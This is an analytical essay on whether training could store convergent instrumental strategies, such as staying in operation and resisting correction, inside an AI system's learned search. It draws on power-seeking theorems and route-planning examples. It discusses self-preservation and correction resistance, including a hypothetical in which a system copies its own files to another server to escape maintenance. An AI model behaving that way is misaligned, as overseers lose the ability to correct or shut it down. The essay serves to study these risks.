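# Convergent instrumental strategies stored inside a trained system's general-purpose search

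## General-purpose search, shared subgoals and resistance to correction

Convergent instrumental strategies are means, such as gaining resources or staying in operation, that help with most goals. Researchers in AI safety have generally expected capable AI systems to arrive at these strategies by reasoning, since a system with almost any goal can work out that it will do better with more resources and achieve little once switched off. Training might instead write the strategies into the part of the system that makes plans, where they would shape its plans whatever its goal. Which of these is right affects whether people could make a misdirected system safe by giving it a different goal.

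### Plans, world models and goals

Someone who needs groceries by Friday plans the trip using what they know, such as when the shops open, how long the drive takes and which evenings are free. That knowledge is a world model, an internal representation that can be used to predict the results of different actions. The plan is the course of action the person settles on, perhaps going to the shop near the office on Thursday evening. If the goal were instead to see a film by Friday, the same person with the same knowledge would produce a different plan. In an AI system that plans, the counterpart of the person's goal is the goal input, the internal representation that specifies what to plan for.

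In *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth (johnswentworth, 2022) defines a general-purpose search as a process that takes in a problem or goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that solves the problem or scores well on the goal. The definition leaves open how the process works inside. It does not require listing whole plans and discarding the bad ones, and people rarely plan that way. In Wentworth's example of a grocery trip, the shopper notices that time is scarce and shops are plentiful, so they pick a free evening first and choose the shop later. The search also does not have to handle every conceivable problem, which no efficient procedure could do. Gathering information, updating the world model and carrying out the plan are separate from the search.

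Wentworth argues that a planning process would accept many goals, even if the system containing it has only one, because good searches call themselves on subproblems. To find a route from Los Angeles to Seattle, a path-finding program looks for routes from Los Angeles to San Francisco or Sacramento, and from there onward. Each leg has its own start and end. A program that could only find routes to Seattle could not be used for the leg to Sacramento, and its designer would have to supply a separate program for each leg. A search that takes the destination as an input can solve all of them. The outermost call takes the system's overall goal as its input and starts further searches on subproblems, each with its own goal input. Wentworth was interested in this structure partly because it suggests that engineers might retarget a trained system by editing the goal input of the outermost call.

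### Why training might produce such a search

Engineers train a neural network with gradient descent, which adjusts the network's parameters in small steps to improve its scores on the training tasks. The network's internal algorithm results from this process rather than from code the engineers write. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) asked when that algorithm would itself be a search algorithm, and their main arguments still frame the debate.

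One argument concerns compression. Turn-by-turn directions through a long maze take many words to write down, whereas a procedure for finding a path through any maze is short. If training favours algorithms with short descriptions, it may find the general maze-solver even when the training data contain only one maze. Wentworth argued that such a preference is to be expected because an algorithm that needs few parameters leaves the rest free to vary, so a larger share of all possible networks implement it and training is more likely to find one of them. He added that recursion strengthens the case for a search that takes its goal as an input, rather than one with a single built-in objective.

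Thane Ruthenis made the other argument in a comment that Wentworth accepted as filling a gap in his essay. Ruthenis pointed out that agents in the real world often meet circumstances unlike any they have met before, so they cannot have memorised the right response. Where failure is fatal, only agents that can solve new problems survive. Ruthenis considered this a direct pressure towards generality, stronger than a bias.

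Hubinger and colleagues had put a similar thought into a toy model. Suppose an environment contains N situations, each calling for its own policy. Training has P bits of optimization to spend, where one bit halves the set of candidate policies. Building a search that contributes x bits in every situation costs f(x) bits, and the remainder goes into tuning responses in advance, spread over all N situations. Each situation then receives

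(P − f(x)) / N + x

bits, and the model assumes that training settles on the x that makes this total largest. As N grows, the tuning spreads thinner, while the search contributes as much as before because it does its work on the spot. Take invented figures of P = 1,000 and f(x) = 10x². With 10 situations the best x is 0.5, and tuning supplies nearly all of the roughly 100 bits that each situation receives. With 200 situations the best x is 10, and the search supplies everything. Real situations overlap, of course, so a response tuned for one will often do for another, and the model exaggerates the effect to that extent.

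### Doubts about the argument

Vendrov (2022) objects, in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, that a search is short to write down but can take a lot of computation to run. Gradient descent works within fixed limits on sequential steps, operations per step and memory, and it selects for the parameters that give the best approximate answer within those limits. Comparing candidate plans uses computation that could have gone into a better ready-made response. Vendrov thought the result might well be a loose bundle of heuristics, rules that steer behaviour without computing the consequences in full. He made an exception for domains such as randomized mazes, which have few regularities that would allow shortcuts.

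Some of this disagreement is about the meaning of "search". Vendrov reserved the word for processes that evaluate many candidates before returning the best, and by that standard a human planner who weighs a few dozen options barely searches. Wentworth's definition covers any general problem-solver. After reading Wentworth's essay, Vendrov wrote that it had moved him substantially towards expecting search inside trained networks, because general methods for producing heuristics do exist, though he kept two reservations.

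The first reservation was that recursion favours search only in networks that can loop back on their own computations, and the transformer, the standard architecture for language models, does not do this within a single pass. It has weakened since 2022 because developers now train language models to write long chains of reasoning before they answer, and a model that reads back its own intermediate steps has a kind of loop.

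His second reservation was that training may not favour compact algorithms. Training commonly includes a penalty on large parameter values, and Vendrov argued that this favours small weights, which need not mean short descriptions. He also argued that if trained networks were compact algorithms with many parameters to spare, engineers should be able to shrink a model like GPT-3 by a factor of 10 to 100, but in practice performance fell sharply after about a factor of two. Lucius Bushnaq, another commenter on Wentworth's essay, replied that a network with half its directions free to vary already occupies a very large region of parameter space. He added that favouring small weights may turn out to be almost the same as favouring low complexity, though he had only partial mathematics for this. The compactness argument is probably the weakest support for general-purpose search, and the argument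 from novel situations does not depend on it.

Rohin Shah, a co-author of the power-seeking theorems described below, questioned how much a search would contribute, even in a system that had one. A model can't compare 10^100 plans using 10^15 operations. It might compare ten plans, or a million, and then most of the skill lies in whatever proposed those plans. Wentworth's point about recursion persuaded Shah that a system with a retargetable search was plausible, but he still expected trained systems to be heavily tuned to their training domains, with search in a minor role. If search hardly matters, changing its goal input will have little effect on what the system does. But a system with a lot of tuned machinery around its search also has more places where training could have left a strategy.

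### Convergent instrumental strategies

Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of almost any design would tend to protect themselves from harm, acquire resources and use them efficiently, and guard their goals against modification. By "drives" Omohundro meant tendencies that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them. In 2012, the philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the general thesis that some means raise the chance of success for many different final goals in many different situations, so a wide range of intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) later started from this passage in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*.

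The claim is about what agents need by default, and it allows exceptions. An agent whose goal is to make paperclips and an agent whose goal is to make diamonds both need energy, matter and time. However, an agent has reason to take only what the job needs if its goal is modest, can be finished in a bounded region with bounded effort, and comes with a penalty on side effects. As a rough test, the reference article *Instrumental convergence* suggests counting a strategy as convergent if the best available policies for something like 90% of goals include it.

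That article also warns against inferring an inborn drive from a behaviour that everyone in a group shares. Air passengers all have tickets because they wanted to get somewhere and needed a ticket to do it, not because they have an inborn urge to buy tickets. On the standard view, an AI system would likewise gather resources because it inferred in each case that they served its goal, and it would stop wherever the inference failed. A subgoal worked out afresh from the current goal and the world model is a re-derived subgoal. *Instrumental convergence* gives human curiosity as an exception. People seek information for its own sake, although natural selection favoured curiosity because information was useful for something else.

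### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Turner and colleagues formalized part of this argument using Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions and receives a reward that depends on the state. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that earns as much reward as possible. They defined the power of a state, roughly, as how well an optimal agent could do from that state on average across many reward functions. They proved that, in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep a range of options open. They also proved that, for agents that maximize their average reward over the long run, optimal policies tend to lead toward larger sets of possible final states. Such policies tend to avoid shutdown because a shut-down agent stays in one state permanently.

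The reasoning can be shown by counting outcomes in the video game Pac-Man. Suppose the player either runs into a ghost and dies, or survives and ends up with a cherry or an apple. The values 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these three outcomes in six ways. Death has the highest value in two of them, so survival is the better choice in the other four. If survival made a thousand different endings available instead of two, death would have the highest value in only one of every 1,001 assignments.

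"Most" here refers to a count over ways of reassigning the same rewards to different states. It does not mean most of the goals a developer would choose, because developers do not pick reward functions at random. The theorems also assume a finite, fully observable environment and an optimal policy. Turner and colleagues noted that real tasks are rarely fully observable and that learned policies are rarely optimal.

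Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, dropped the requirement of optimality. They showed that a similar tendency holds for any decision procedure if permuting its parameters can switch its choices from the smaller set of outcomes to the larger one in enough different ways. They call such procedures "retargetable", a broader use of the word than Wentworth's. When they apply the idea to reinforcement learning, changing the reward retargets the training process, not a search inside the finished system. They also caution that a system trained on a reward need not have that reward as its goal.

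*The Veto Variable*, a preprint from September 2026, reviews these results together with an extension by Krakovna and Kramar (2023) to goals that agents learn in training. The preprint treats it as an open empirical question whether trained frontier systems internally represent shutdown as having negative value. The theorems can't settle this because they only describe which actions suit which rewards. An agent that works out each time that it should avoid shutdown could follow exactly the same policy as one in which training has stored the avoidance.

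### Correction resistance and the hypothesis

Correction resistance means acting to prevent or undo a shutdown, modification or change of goal by the people in charge. It follows from the same reasoning as the other convergent strategies. A system stops working towards its goal if it is shut down or given a new one, so either event would hinder most goals. Turner and colleagues concluded that if a hypothetical real-world agent that optimizes average reward misbehaved and its designers tried to deactivate it, it would generally stop them if it physically could.

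If that resistance is a re-derived subgoal, it depends on the goal that produced it. Suppose engineers replace the goal with a deferential one, under which accepting correction scores better than preventing it. Resistance would no longer serve the goal, so the search would return plans that allow correction. The hypothesis examined here is that training might store some strategies in the general-purpose search itself. Staying in operation and keeping resources help across a great many training tasks, so the search might come to contain them as strategies that shape plans without being inferred from the current goal. Changing the goal would not remove these stored strategies, so the system might still resist correction.

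## What a search can store, and how a stored strategy differs from a goal or a fresh inference

A search can store several kinds of material. Some only make the search faster, while others can change the plan it returns. The grocery shopper who looks for a free evening first is following a heuristic, a rule that guides a search before it has worked out the consequences in full. The same rule would work equally well for planning a workout or a visit to friends. The shopper also remembers the quickest way from the office to the car park instead of working it out each time. That memory is a cached solution, a saved answer to a recurring subproblem.

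Two kinds of heuristic act at different points in the search. A proposal tendency affects which options the search considers first, or considers at all. For example, the same supermarket might always come to mind when a shopper needs groceries. A value estimate rates how promising an intermediate state looks before the search has worked out where it leads. Being near home at six with two free hours looks like a good position for buying groceries, even before the shopper checks which shops are open. Some chess engines use trained networks for both.

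A proposal tendency can settle the plan even if the search judges every option correctly. Oliver Sourbut, commenting on Wentworth's essay, divided deliberation into proposing options and weighing them. His example was fitting an equation to data by least squares, a standard problem in statistics. A practised problem-solver recognises the problem, recalls that inverting a matrix will solve it, judges that this will work and goes ahead without considering a second option. In such a case, the weighing stage can only accept or reject what the proposal stage supplies.

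### How problem relaxation produces heuristics

Heuristics are usually specialised. Straight-line distance, for example, helps with finding routes but not with moderating an online debate. Wentworth asked how a search could rely on such rules and still accept many different goals. Part of his answer was that there are general methods for making new heuristics, and the best understood is problem relaxation. Pearl, in *On the Discovery and Generation of Certain Heuristics*, showed that one can derive typical heuristics for several popular problems by deleting constraints from the original problem and solving the simpler one that remains.

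In a maze, the constraints are the walls. Without them, the shortest path to the exit is a straight line, and its length is easy to calculate. The search can then use that length to estimate the distance left to travel in the real maze.

A\*, a standard path-finding algorithm, extends the path with the lowest sum of distance covered and estimated distance remaining. Suppose it has followed a left-hand corridor for 4 metres, to a point 9 metres from the exit in a straight line, and a right-hand corridor for 6 metres, to a point 3 metres from the exit. With straight-line distance as the estimate, the totals are 13 metres on the left and 9 on the right, so the search continues on the right. If the right-hand corridor then winds away from the exit and its total rises above 13, the search returns to the left.

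The straight-line estimate can never be too high. Any route that respects the walls would also be a route if the walls were gone, so the best route without walls cannot be longer than the best route with them. The *Heuristic Search* section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* makes this argument for relaxed problems in general. So once A\* reaches the exit with a total no higher than the estimate for any unexplored corridor, no other route can be shorter. The heuristic affects the order of the search and how long it takes, but the route is still the best one.

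An estimate that can be too high offers no such guarantee. *Route Planning in Transportation Networks* (Bast, Delling and colleagues, 2015) describes a version of A\* that finds the quickest drive. It estimates travel time by dividing the straight-line distance by the highest speed possible anywhere on the network, so the estimate is never too high. Dividing by a lower speed makes the search faster, but the answer may be wrong.

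In an invented example, a town is 65 km away, and a direct country road gets there in 50 minutes. A motorway junction, also 65 km from the town, is 5 minutes away, and the drive from there takes 35 minutes, for a total of 40. If the search assumes the network's top speed of 130 km/h, it estimates at least 30 minutes from the junction, or 35 in total. That is less than 50, so it explores the motorway and finds the quicker route. If it assumes 65 km/h, it estimates 60 minutes from the junction, or 65 in total, so it reaches the town by the country road and stops before exploring the motorway.

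Even a sound estimate protects the final plan only if the search runs long enough. A search with only enough compute to examine ten plans will return the best of those ten, and its heuristics will have determined which ten it examined. Stored material therefore has more influence on the final plan when the system has less compute.

A method for making heuristics, such as relaxation, also differs from the heuristics it makes. Leon Lang, another commenter on Wentworth's essay, wrote that a heuristic takes in a problem and returns a solution or an easier problem, whereas a generator of heuristics takes in a problem and returns a heuristic. If a search relaxes each problem afresh, its heuristics change whenever the goal does. A heuristic stored directly by training adapts only as far as it takes the goal as an input. "Prefer corridors that point towards the exit" still makes sense after someone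 moves the exit, but "turn left at the fountain" may not. Wentworth expected trained searches to use generators, stored heuristics that suit many goals in the same environment, or possibly both. The hypothesis that training stores convergent strategies concerns the stored heuristics, because one made afresh from the current goal is not kept when the goal changes.

### Whether a cached solution is a heuristic

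Wentworth did not count cached solutions as heuristics. In a side note he wrote that caching "mostly doesn't steer the search process, just speed it up". Lucius Bushnaq replied that caching looked like a heuristic to him. He saw caching and relaxation as following the same general rule, which is to find the most closely related problem that seems easy when a problem is hard. Relaxation makes the related problem easy by removing constraints, while caching relies on a related problem the searcher has already solved.

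Antoine de Scorraille compared cached solutions to memoization, a programming technique in which a program stores a function's results and looks them up when the same inputs recur. De Scorraille also compared heuristics to lazy evaluation, because they guide a search by reducing the space it has to cover. Lazy evaluation delays a calculation until its result is needed, so the program skips calculations whose results it never needs.

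Memoization is a good match for what Wentworth had in mind, since a memoized function returns exactly what it would have returned anyway. Lazy evaluation is a weaker match because it does not normally change a program's result, whereas a heuristic can, as the motorway case shows.

Bushnaq's objection is strongest when the saved answer belongs to a problem that resembles the current one but isn't identical to it. Suppose the shopper's quickest weekday route to the car park crosses a square that holds a market on Saturdays. Remembering the route on a weekday only saves them the time of working it out again, but following it on a Saturday takes them into the crowd.

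So the label matters less than whether a stored item can change the final plan. One can check this by comparing the plan the search returns using the item with the plan it would return without the item, given ample time. If the plans are the same, the item has only saved time, and the current goal still determines what the system does. If they differ, the item has changed the plan, though not necessarily for the worse by the standard of the goal. Two plans may satisfy the goal equally well because it doesn't depend on some difference between them, such as whether spare copies of the system exist, and a stored item can then determine which plan the search returns.

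### Transit-node routing

Route planning on road maps is a clear example, because engineers have worked out exactly when the stored answers hold. Wentworth's talk *Mazes and Duality* describes a small version of the idea. Before solving a maze, one can look for a barrier that divides it in two except for a single gap. Any route from one side to the other must pass through the gap, so the problem splits into two shorter ones. The same gap can be reused for any other start and end on opposite sides.

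Road networks have something similar. In 2007, Bast, Funke and colleagues, in *In Transit to Constant Time Shortest-Path Queries in Road Networks*, started from the observation that a driver going far away leaves the local area through one of a few important junctions. The road map of the United States they used has about 24 million nodes, which are mostly junctions. They found that about 10,000 of these, which they called transit nodes, were enough to cover the shortest paths between all places that are not too close together. Each place needs only about ten of them as its own access nodes, the hubs that a driver reaches first when going far. Their program calculates the distances between all pairs of hubs in advance, along with the distance from every place to its access nodes. For a start s and a destination t that are far enough apart, the shortest distance is then

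d(s, t) = min { d(s, u) + d(u, v) + d(v, t) }

where u ranges over the access nodes of the start and v over those of the destination.

In an example with one hub at each end, the start is 2 km from hub A, hub A is 30 km from hub B, and hub B is 3 km from the destination, so the trip is 35 km long. With four hubs at each end, the program would look up 16 hub-to-hub distances and keep the smallest total.

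On a map of Western Europe, Dijkstra's algorithm, which works outward from the start without stored distances, takes an average of about 2.2 seconds, according to the survey by Bast, Delling and colleagues. A later version of transit-node routing, which uses stored distances, took about 2.1 microseconds, roughly a million times less.

If the driver picks a new destination 5 km from hub B, the answer becomes 2 + 30 + 5 = 37 km. The stored 30 km does not depend on which of these destinations the driver wants, and the same table works for millions of other destinations.

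It does not serve all of them, though. Suppose the driver wants to visit a neighbour 1 km away who also lives 2 km from hub A. Going through the hub would make the trip 4 km. The program therefore includes a locality filter, which picks out trips for which the hub table may be wrong and sends them to an ordinary search. Arz, Luxen and Sanders (2013), in *Transit Node Routing Reconsidered*, made the filter one of the four parts of their formal definition, alongside the set of hubs, the distance table and the list of access nodes for each place. The filter has to catch every trip for which no shortest route passes through a hub, because missing one can produce a wrong answer. It may also catch some trips that the table could have handled, but this only makes the answer slower, since the ordinary search still finds the right distance.

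The hub table saves time without introducing errors only because this filter works. Even specialists find such things hard to get right. According to the survey, researchers later found a flaw in a faster way of preparing the data for one early version of the method, which could have produced routes longer than necessary. The slower original preparation was correct. Training a neural network involves no proof that stored answers will be used only where they apply. A network might store answers with a good test of when they apply, a poor one, or none.

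### Goals inside and outside the class a store was built for

Now suppose the driver wants to avoid the hubs. The best route that does so is 41 km long. The table's distances are all still correct, but it gives 35 km by way of hubs A and B, so a program that relies on it will send the driver through the places they asked to avoid. The locality filter won't catch the error because it tests whether a trip is too short for the table, and this trip is not short.

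The same table could still help a program that used it differently. Avoiding the hubs adds a constraint, so the original problem is a relaxed version of the new one, and 35 km is a lower limit on the new distance. A search that uses the stored figures only as estimates, and checks each route against the new goal, will find the 41 km route. Bast, Delling and colleagues report the same property for ALT, a form of A\* that calculates its estimates from stored distances to a few landmarks. When traffic makes roads slower, ALT still gives correct answers with its old data, though it may take longer. Ruling out a junction is equivalent to making it infinitely slow. But a new road could make some true distances shorter than the stored estimates, and the search could then return a wrong answer. Whether old data misleads a search depends on how the goal has changed and on whether the search treats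 the data as an answer or as an estimate to be checked.

Navigation systems have to serve different goals, since people ask for cycling routes, shortest distances or routes without motorways. In *Customizable Route Planning*, Delling, Goldberg and colleagues pointed out that several of the fastest methods, including transit-node routing, rely on the quickest routes between distant areas tending to share the same major roads. This holds less well for costs other than travel time. They therefore separated the layout of the roads, which rarely changes, from the cost function, which expresses what the user wants. The program divides the map into cells once, then recalculates the cost of crossing each cell for each new cost function.

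On a European map with 18 million nodes, this recalculation took about 5 seconds for either travel time or distance. Contraction hierarchies, a method that ranks junctions by importance and adds shortcuts past the less important ones, took longer to prepare. Its quicker version needed about 3 minutes for travel time and about 21 minutes for distance. However, *Optimized Customizable Route Planning in Large Road Networks with Batch Processing* (2026) notes that recalculation usually takes more time than it saves when every request brings a new cost function, and that an ordinary search without stored data does better in that case.

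Delling and colleagues could update their store because they knew which parts of it depended on the cost function. Nobody makes that separation inside a trained network, so facts that hold for any goal may be mixed with choices that were right only for the goals used in training.

A stored item only saves time if the search, given long enough, would have produced the same final plan without it. Whether this holds depends on the goal. The hub table only saves time when the goal is to reach a new, distant destination, but it changes the plan when the goal is to avoid the hubs.

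The same division applies to a search that has stored the strategy of staying in operation. If engineers change its task from making paperclips to making diamonds, the new goal probably lies inside the class, because both jobs need a running system. A deferential goal lies outside the class because it gives a low score to the step that the stored strategy supplies, much as the nervous driver's goal rules out the junctions that the hub table relies on. How different two goals look is therefore a poor guide to whether the strategy suits both. It suits making paperclips and making diamonds, which have little in common, but adding "and let us switch you off" to the original task could be enough to make it wrong. Likewise, a system that adapts well to a hundred new tasks may still have trouble with a deferential goal if all hundred tasks reward staying in operation.

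### Four explanations for the same behaviour

Suppose an AI system that manages a company's stock learns that engineers will take it offline overnight for maintenance and change some of its parameters. Before they begin, and without being asked, it copies its own files to another server, where the old version could keep running after the change. There are at least four possible explanations for this behavior.

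The copying may be a re-derived subgoal. The system's goal might be to finish a stock report by Friday, and its world model might predict that the maintenance will delete unfinished work. The search then finds that making a copy raises the chance of finishing the report. This reason for copying disappears if the engineers cancel the report or show that the work is safe.

The system might instead have its own continuation as a final goal, pursued for no further purpose. It would then have reason to copy itself even after finishing the report, and to accept a worse report in exchange for a safer copy. If the engineers blocked the other server, the search would look for another way to keep the old version running.

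Imitation of human text is a third possibility if the system is built on a language model. Human text includes manuals with instructions to make backups before maintenance, and many stories in which machines escape before anyone can switch them off. A model trained on such text may produce the copying command because it resembles what usually comes next, without any search comparing the results of copying and not copying. The behaviour would then depend heavily on how the maintenance notice is worded. It might appear when the notice resembles the opening of one of those stories but not when the notice describes the same maintenance dryly.

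Finally, training may have stored the strategy in the search. A proposal tendency could lead the search to consider copying first, and perhaps to consider nothing else, before any interruption. A value estimate could rate states with a spare copy highly. A cached solution might be harmless or not, depending on the question it answers. A saved routine for copying files is used only after the search has decided to copy something, whereas a saved answer to what to do before an interruption already contains the decision to copy.

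Value estimates are the hardest of these to tell apart from a final goal, since both lead the search to look for any plan that ends with a spare copy. But an estimate is a prediction of how well the current goal will turn out, and it can be wrong. If the search then calculates that the copy does nothing for the goal, that result should replace the estimate. No calculation can correct a final goal in this way. However, a search that always stops before this calculation will behave as if it had the final goal. The remaining difference is then where the preference is located. Replacing the goal removes the preference if it is in the goal input, but may not if it is in the search.

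The copied files fit all four explanations, so telling them apart requires changing something and seeing whether the copying continues.

| Source of the copying | Engineers show that the unfinished work is safe | Engineers install a deferential goal | Someone rewords the notice but keeps the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-derived subgoal | Stops | Stops | Continues |
| Final goal of continuing to exist | Continues | Stops, if the goal input held the old goal | Continues |
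| Imitation of human text | Depends on how they phrase it | May continue | May stop |
| Stored strategy | May continue | May continue | Probably continues |

These predictions are tendencies, and real cases may combine several sources. The idea of copying might come from human text, and a search might then evaluate it and adopt it because it helps with the report. A stored strategy might also respond to particular words if those words usually came before an interruption in training.

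If the engineers wanted a backup of the old version, a search with a deferential goal could correctly decide to make one. So copying after the change of goal is evidence of a stored strategy or of imitation only if the system had enough information to work out that the engineers did not want the copy.

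## Why training might store strategies that serve many goals

Almost any capable search could work out that more resources would help with its current goal. The usual argument for why training would store that conclusion anyway is that doing so saves computation. A search has limited computation, either because the network has a fixed number of layers or because it can write only so much reasoning before it has to act. The same subproblems come up in many different tasks, so if the network stores the answer to one of them, the search can use the saved computation on the parts of a task that are new. The answers most worth storing are the ones that help with the most goals, and convergent instrumental strategies help with most goals by definition.

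Suppose a subproblem comes up in a fraction p of the training tasks. Working it out takes c operations, and looking up a stored answer takes l. Storing the answer then saves an average of

p(c − l)

operations per task. In an invented example, working out an answer takes 1,000 operations and looking it up takes 50. If the subproblem comes up in 40 per cent of tasks, storing the answer saves 380 operations per task. If it comes up in one task in 10,000, the saving is about 0.1. Ordinary training gives no credit for saved operations as such, so even the larger saving matters only if the search can use it to score better. Stored answers also take up parameters that could hold something else, and sometimes they are wrong.

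In his essay on general-purpose search, Wentworth wrote that convergent subproblems recur across many different goals, so caching their solutions speeds up search in general. In a discussion with Shah about retargeting, he suggested viewing convergent subgoals themselves as heuristics that are probably specific to the environment but not to the goal. The hypothesis depends more on the second statement, because Wentworth thought cached solutions mostly don't affect where a search goes.

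He reasoned that an environment has stable constraints, such as physical laws, human laws and shortages of time and money, and that the same few constraints usually limit what anyone can achieve. Someone short of money does well to check prices first, whether they are planning a holiday or a new kitchen. The rule still helps if their plans change, but not if they become rich. Checking prices first only affects the order in which a person considers things, whereas a rule to build up savings responds to the same shortage by adding a step to the plan. The second sort of rule is the one that could cause trouble under a new goal.

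### Common subtasks and general intelligence

The pseudonymous writer tailcalled (2022) argues in *Instrumental convergence is what makes general intelligence possible* that general intelligence is possible because real tasks share subtasks, so a system with good methods for the common ones will do well on many tasks. According to the "no free lunch" theorems, every algorithm does equally well on average over all possible tasks. For example, a program that does arithmetic correctly will do well on a test that gives a point for each correct sum and badly on one that takes a point away, and across all conceivable tests these results cancel out. They don't cancel out in the real world, because people need correct sums far more often than incorrect ones.

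tailcalled counted gaining resources among these subtasks, along with humbler ones such as multiplying large matrices. "Acquire resources" is not a single action that a system can simply take. It requires a lot of detailed knowledge, which a system has to get from somewhere, and training is one possible source.

Logan Zoellner objected in a comment that simplicity, rather than shared subgoals, explains general intelligence. Winning at Go and factoring large integers have no subgoals in common, but Zoellner argued that an algorithm that favours simple hypotheses would do well at both. tailcalled replied that Go programs exploit patterns that recur across games of Go, and that factoring programs are quite different from Go programs. The two tasks do both need computing power. Both accounts of general intelligence are compatible with the claim that realistic tasks have many subproblems in common.

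Erik Jenner's objection bears more directly on whether a system resists correction. An AI system that develops nanotechnology needs laboratories and computers. It might also improve its chances by preventing people from interfering, but the people who want the nanotechnology don't need the system to do that. Jenner concluded that people shouldn't give up on limiting power-seeking just because some of it is useful. tailcalled replied that a system could build a lot of infrastructure without using it against the people it defers to.

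The argument about common subtasks therefore better supports stored methods than stored tendencies to use them. A generally capable system must have methods for getting money, access and computing power, but it might use them only when its current goal calls for them, just as a locksmith who can open most doors leaves nearly all of them shut. Supporting the hypothesis also requires showing that training can favour a preference for a means for its own sake.

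### The optimal-reward experiments

Small learning agents provide some evidence of this. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to obtain as much reward as it can, and designers normally reward the result they want. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) separated the reward from the desired result. They measured each agent's success by its "fitness", a stand-in for reproductive success, and searched for the reward function that led agents to the highest fitness.

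Their first experiment used a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. An agent gained a point of fitness for each time step it wasn't hungry. Water earned no fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. The corners varied between environments, so each agent had to learn its own route during its life of 75,000 steps. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, each based on whether the agent was hungry and whether it was thirsty.

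The best of these reward functions penalised thirst. A hungry agent received −0.05 per step if it was also thirsty and −0.01 if it was not. Every function that outperformed the best hunger-only function included some penalty for thirst, and fitness peaked when the penalty was 0.04. With some other reward functions, agents spent far less time thirsty but didn't eat often enough.

In a second experiment, the food was in closed boxes, and the agent had to eat immediately after opening one or the food would escape. In one version, the boxes were empty for the first 10,000 of an agent's 20,000 steps. The best of 54,000 reward functions gave a hungry agent a smaller penalty just after it opened a box. Agents with this reward learned to open boxes while there was still nothing to eat, whereas agents whose reward depended only on eating had to start learning when the food arrived.

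Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, later found a much larger effect. Their agent looked for worms at the ends of three corridors. Whenever it ate one, a new worm appeared at the end of another corridor, out of sight until the agent went there. The agent planned with a learned model, but the model did not track where the agent had already looked and kept predicting food where the agent had eaten before. When eating was the only source of reward, the agent usually got stuck and ate about one worm in 10,000 steps on average. An agent that moved at random ate about 60. The best reward function put most of its weight on actions the agent had not taken recently, and with it the agent ate about 409.

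Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, measured how such gains depend on the agent's limits. They used the same corridors but let the agent see the worm, and varied how many steps ahead it could plan. From the worst position, it had to look eight steps ahead to find a plan that ended in eating. An agent that looked only three steps ahead often saw no difference between its options, so a reward for trying something it had not done recently gave it a basis for choosing. At some depths, this reward helped at least as much as looking two steps further ahead. Once the agent could look eight steps ahead, no other reward function could improve on rewarding only eating.

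Sorg and colleagues expected the same pattern elsewhere, with rewards for intermediate steps helping less as agents become less limited. This weakens the case for storing self-protection in a capable system. A system that can write pages of reasoning needs no help with the step or two from having a goal to wanting to stay in operation long enough to reach it. But it might need help noticing that a change to a permissions file will shut it down tomorrow. If training stores anything useful about self-protection, it may be cues for recognising threats more than the conclusion that threats are bad.

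The experiments also differ from neural network training because the researchers searched only over reward functions, so any useful preference had to be stored in the reward, which determines what the agent tries to achieve. Gradient descent can adjust the whole network. It could improve the world model so that the agent remembers which corridors it has checked, instead of storing a preference for new corridors. Sorg and colleagues tested an agent that remembered this, and it ate about 50% more than the agent with the best reward and the faulty model.

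A shaping reward is a closer counterpart to a preference stored in the search. It is an extra reward that speeds up learning without changing which behaviour is best. Singh and colleagues cite Wiewiora's proof that adding one is equivalent to starting the agent with different value estimates. The agent corrects these estimates as it learns, so their effect fades. Singh and colleagues therefore argue that shaping rewards can't make up for a permanent limitation such as the faulty model. The same process could remove a stored estimate that no longer suited an AI system's goal, provided the system kept learning and met situations that exposed the mistake. The correction would not happen if engineers changed the goal and then kept the parameters fixed.

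### Evolved drives as a precedent

Singh and colleagues intended their experiments to model how animals came to have drives. Natural selection favours animals that leave more offspring, but the animals themselves pursue food, sex and novelty. Hungry rats sometimes explore an unfamiliar space instead of eating, and will cross electrified grids to reach such a space. Monkeys will press a bar to look out of a window.

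Evolution appears to have built curiosity in directly. Singh and colleagues review two findings against some psychologists' explanation that animals learn to be curious because exploring has led to food or relief from pain. Children explore very soon after birth, before they have had much opportunity to learn such a connection. Exploring also stays attractive when it no longer leads to any other reward, whereas a learned association normally fades. Singh and colleagues also quote Samuelson and Swinkels, who argued that a creature that fully understood the world would do best if it simply wanted as many descendants as possible, but that a creature without that understanding does better if it also wants the things that lead to having descendants.

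Evolution is an optimization process with a single criterion, reproductive fitness, and it produced humans, who are general planners that value some means to reproduction for their own sake. For example, people still want sex when they use contraception, even though the drive evolved because it led to offspring.

However, a newborn animal knows very little about its surroundings, and its drives guide it while it learns, whereas a language model has usually absorbed a great deal about the world from text before developers train it to carry out tasks. By Samuelson and Swinkels's reasoning, the model should have less use for built-in preferences. Developers can also score each task, and sometimes each step, while natural selection works through survival and reproduction over whole lifetimes. More frequent scoring reduces the need for internal preferences, although developers who score intermediate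 steps might end up rewarding convergent means directly.

Animals' ancestors regularly met predators, and the ones that escaped could reproduce. An AI system in training may never face a comparable threat.

It is also unclear whether drives such as the fear of death are comparable to stored strategies. People still fear death after changing jobs, but this probably doesn't show a strategy surviving a change of goal, because the job was probably never the person's overall goal. Changing it is more like changing the input to a search on a subproblem. If fear of death is one of the person's goals, its AI counterpart is a final goal of continuing to exist, not a stored strategy.

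### Learning to value a means during training

Training can also produce a preference for a means when the means and the intended result nearly always occur together. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) discusses goal misgeneralization, in which a system acts competently in new circumstances but pursues the wrong goal. One example is an agent that learned to open boxes with keys while keys were scarce, then kept collecting keys when it had more than it could use. Valuing keys had worked well in training because there was always another box to open.

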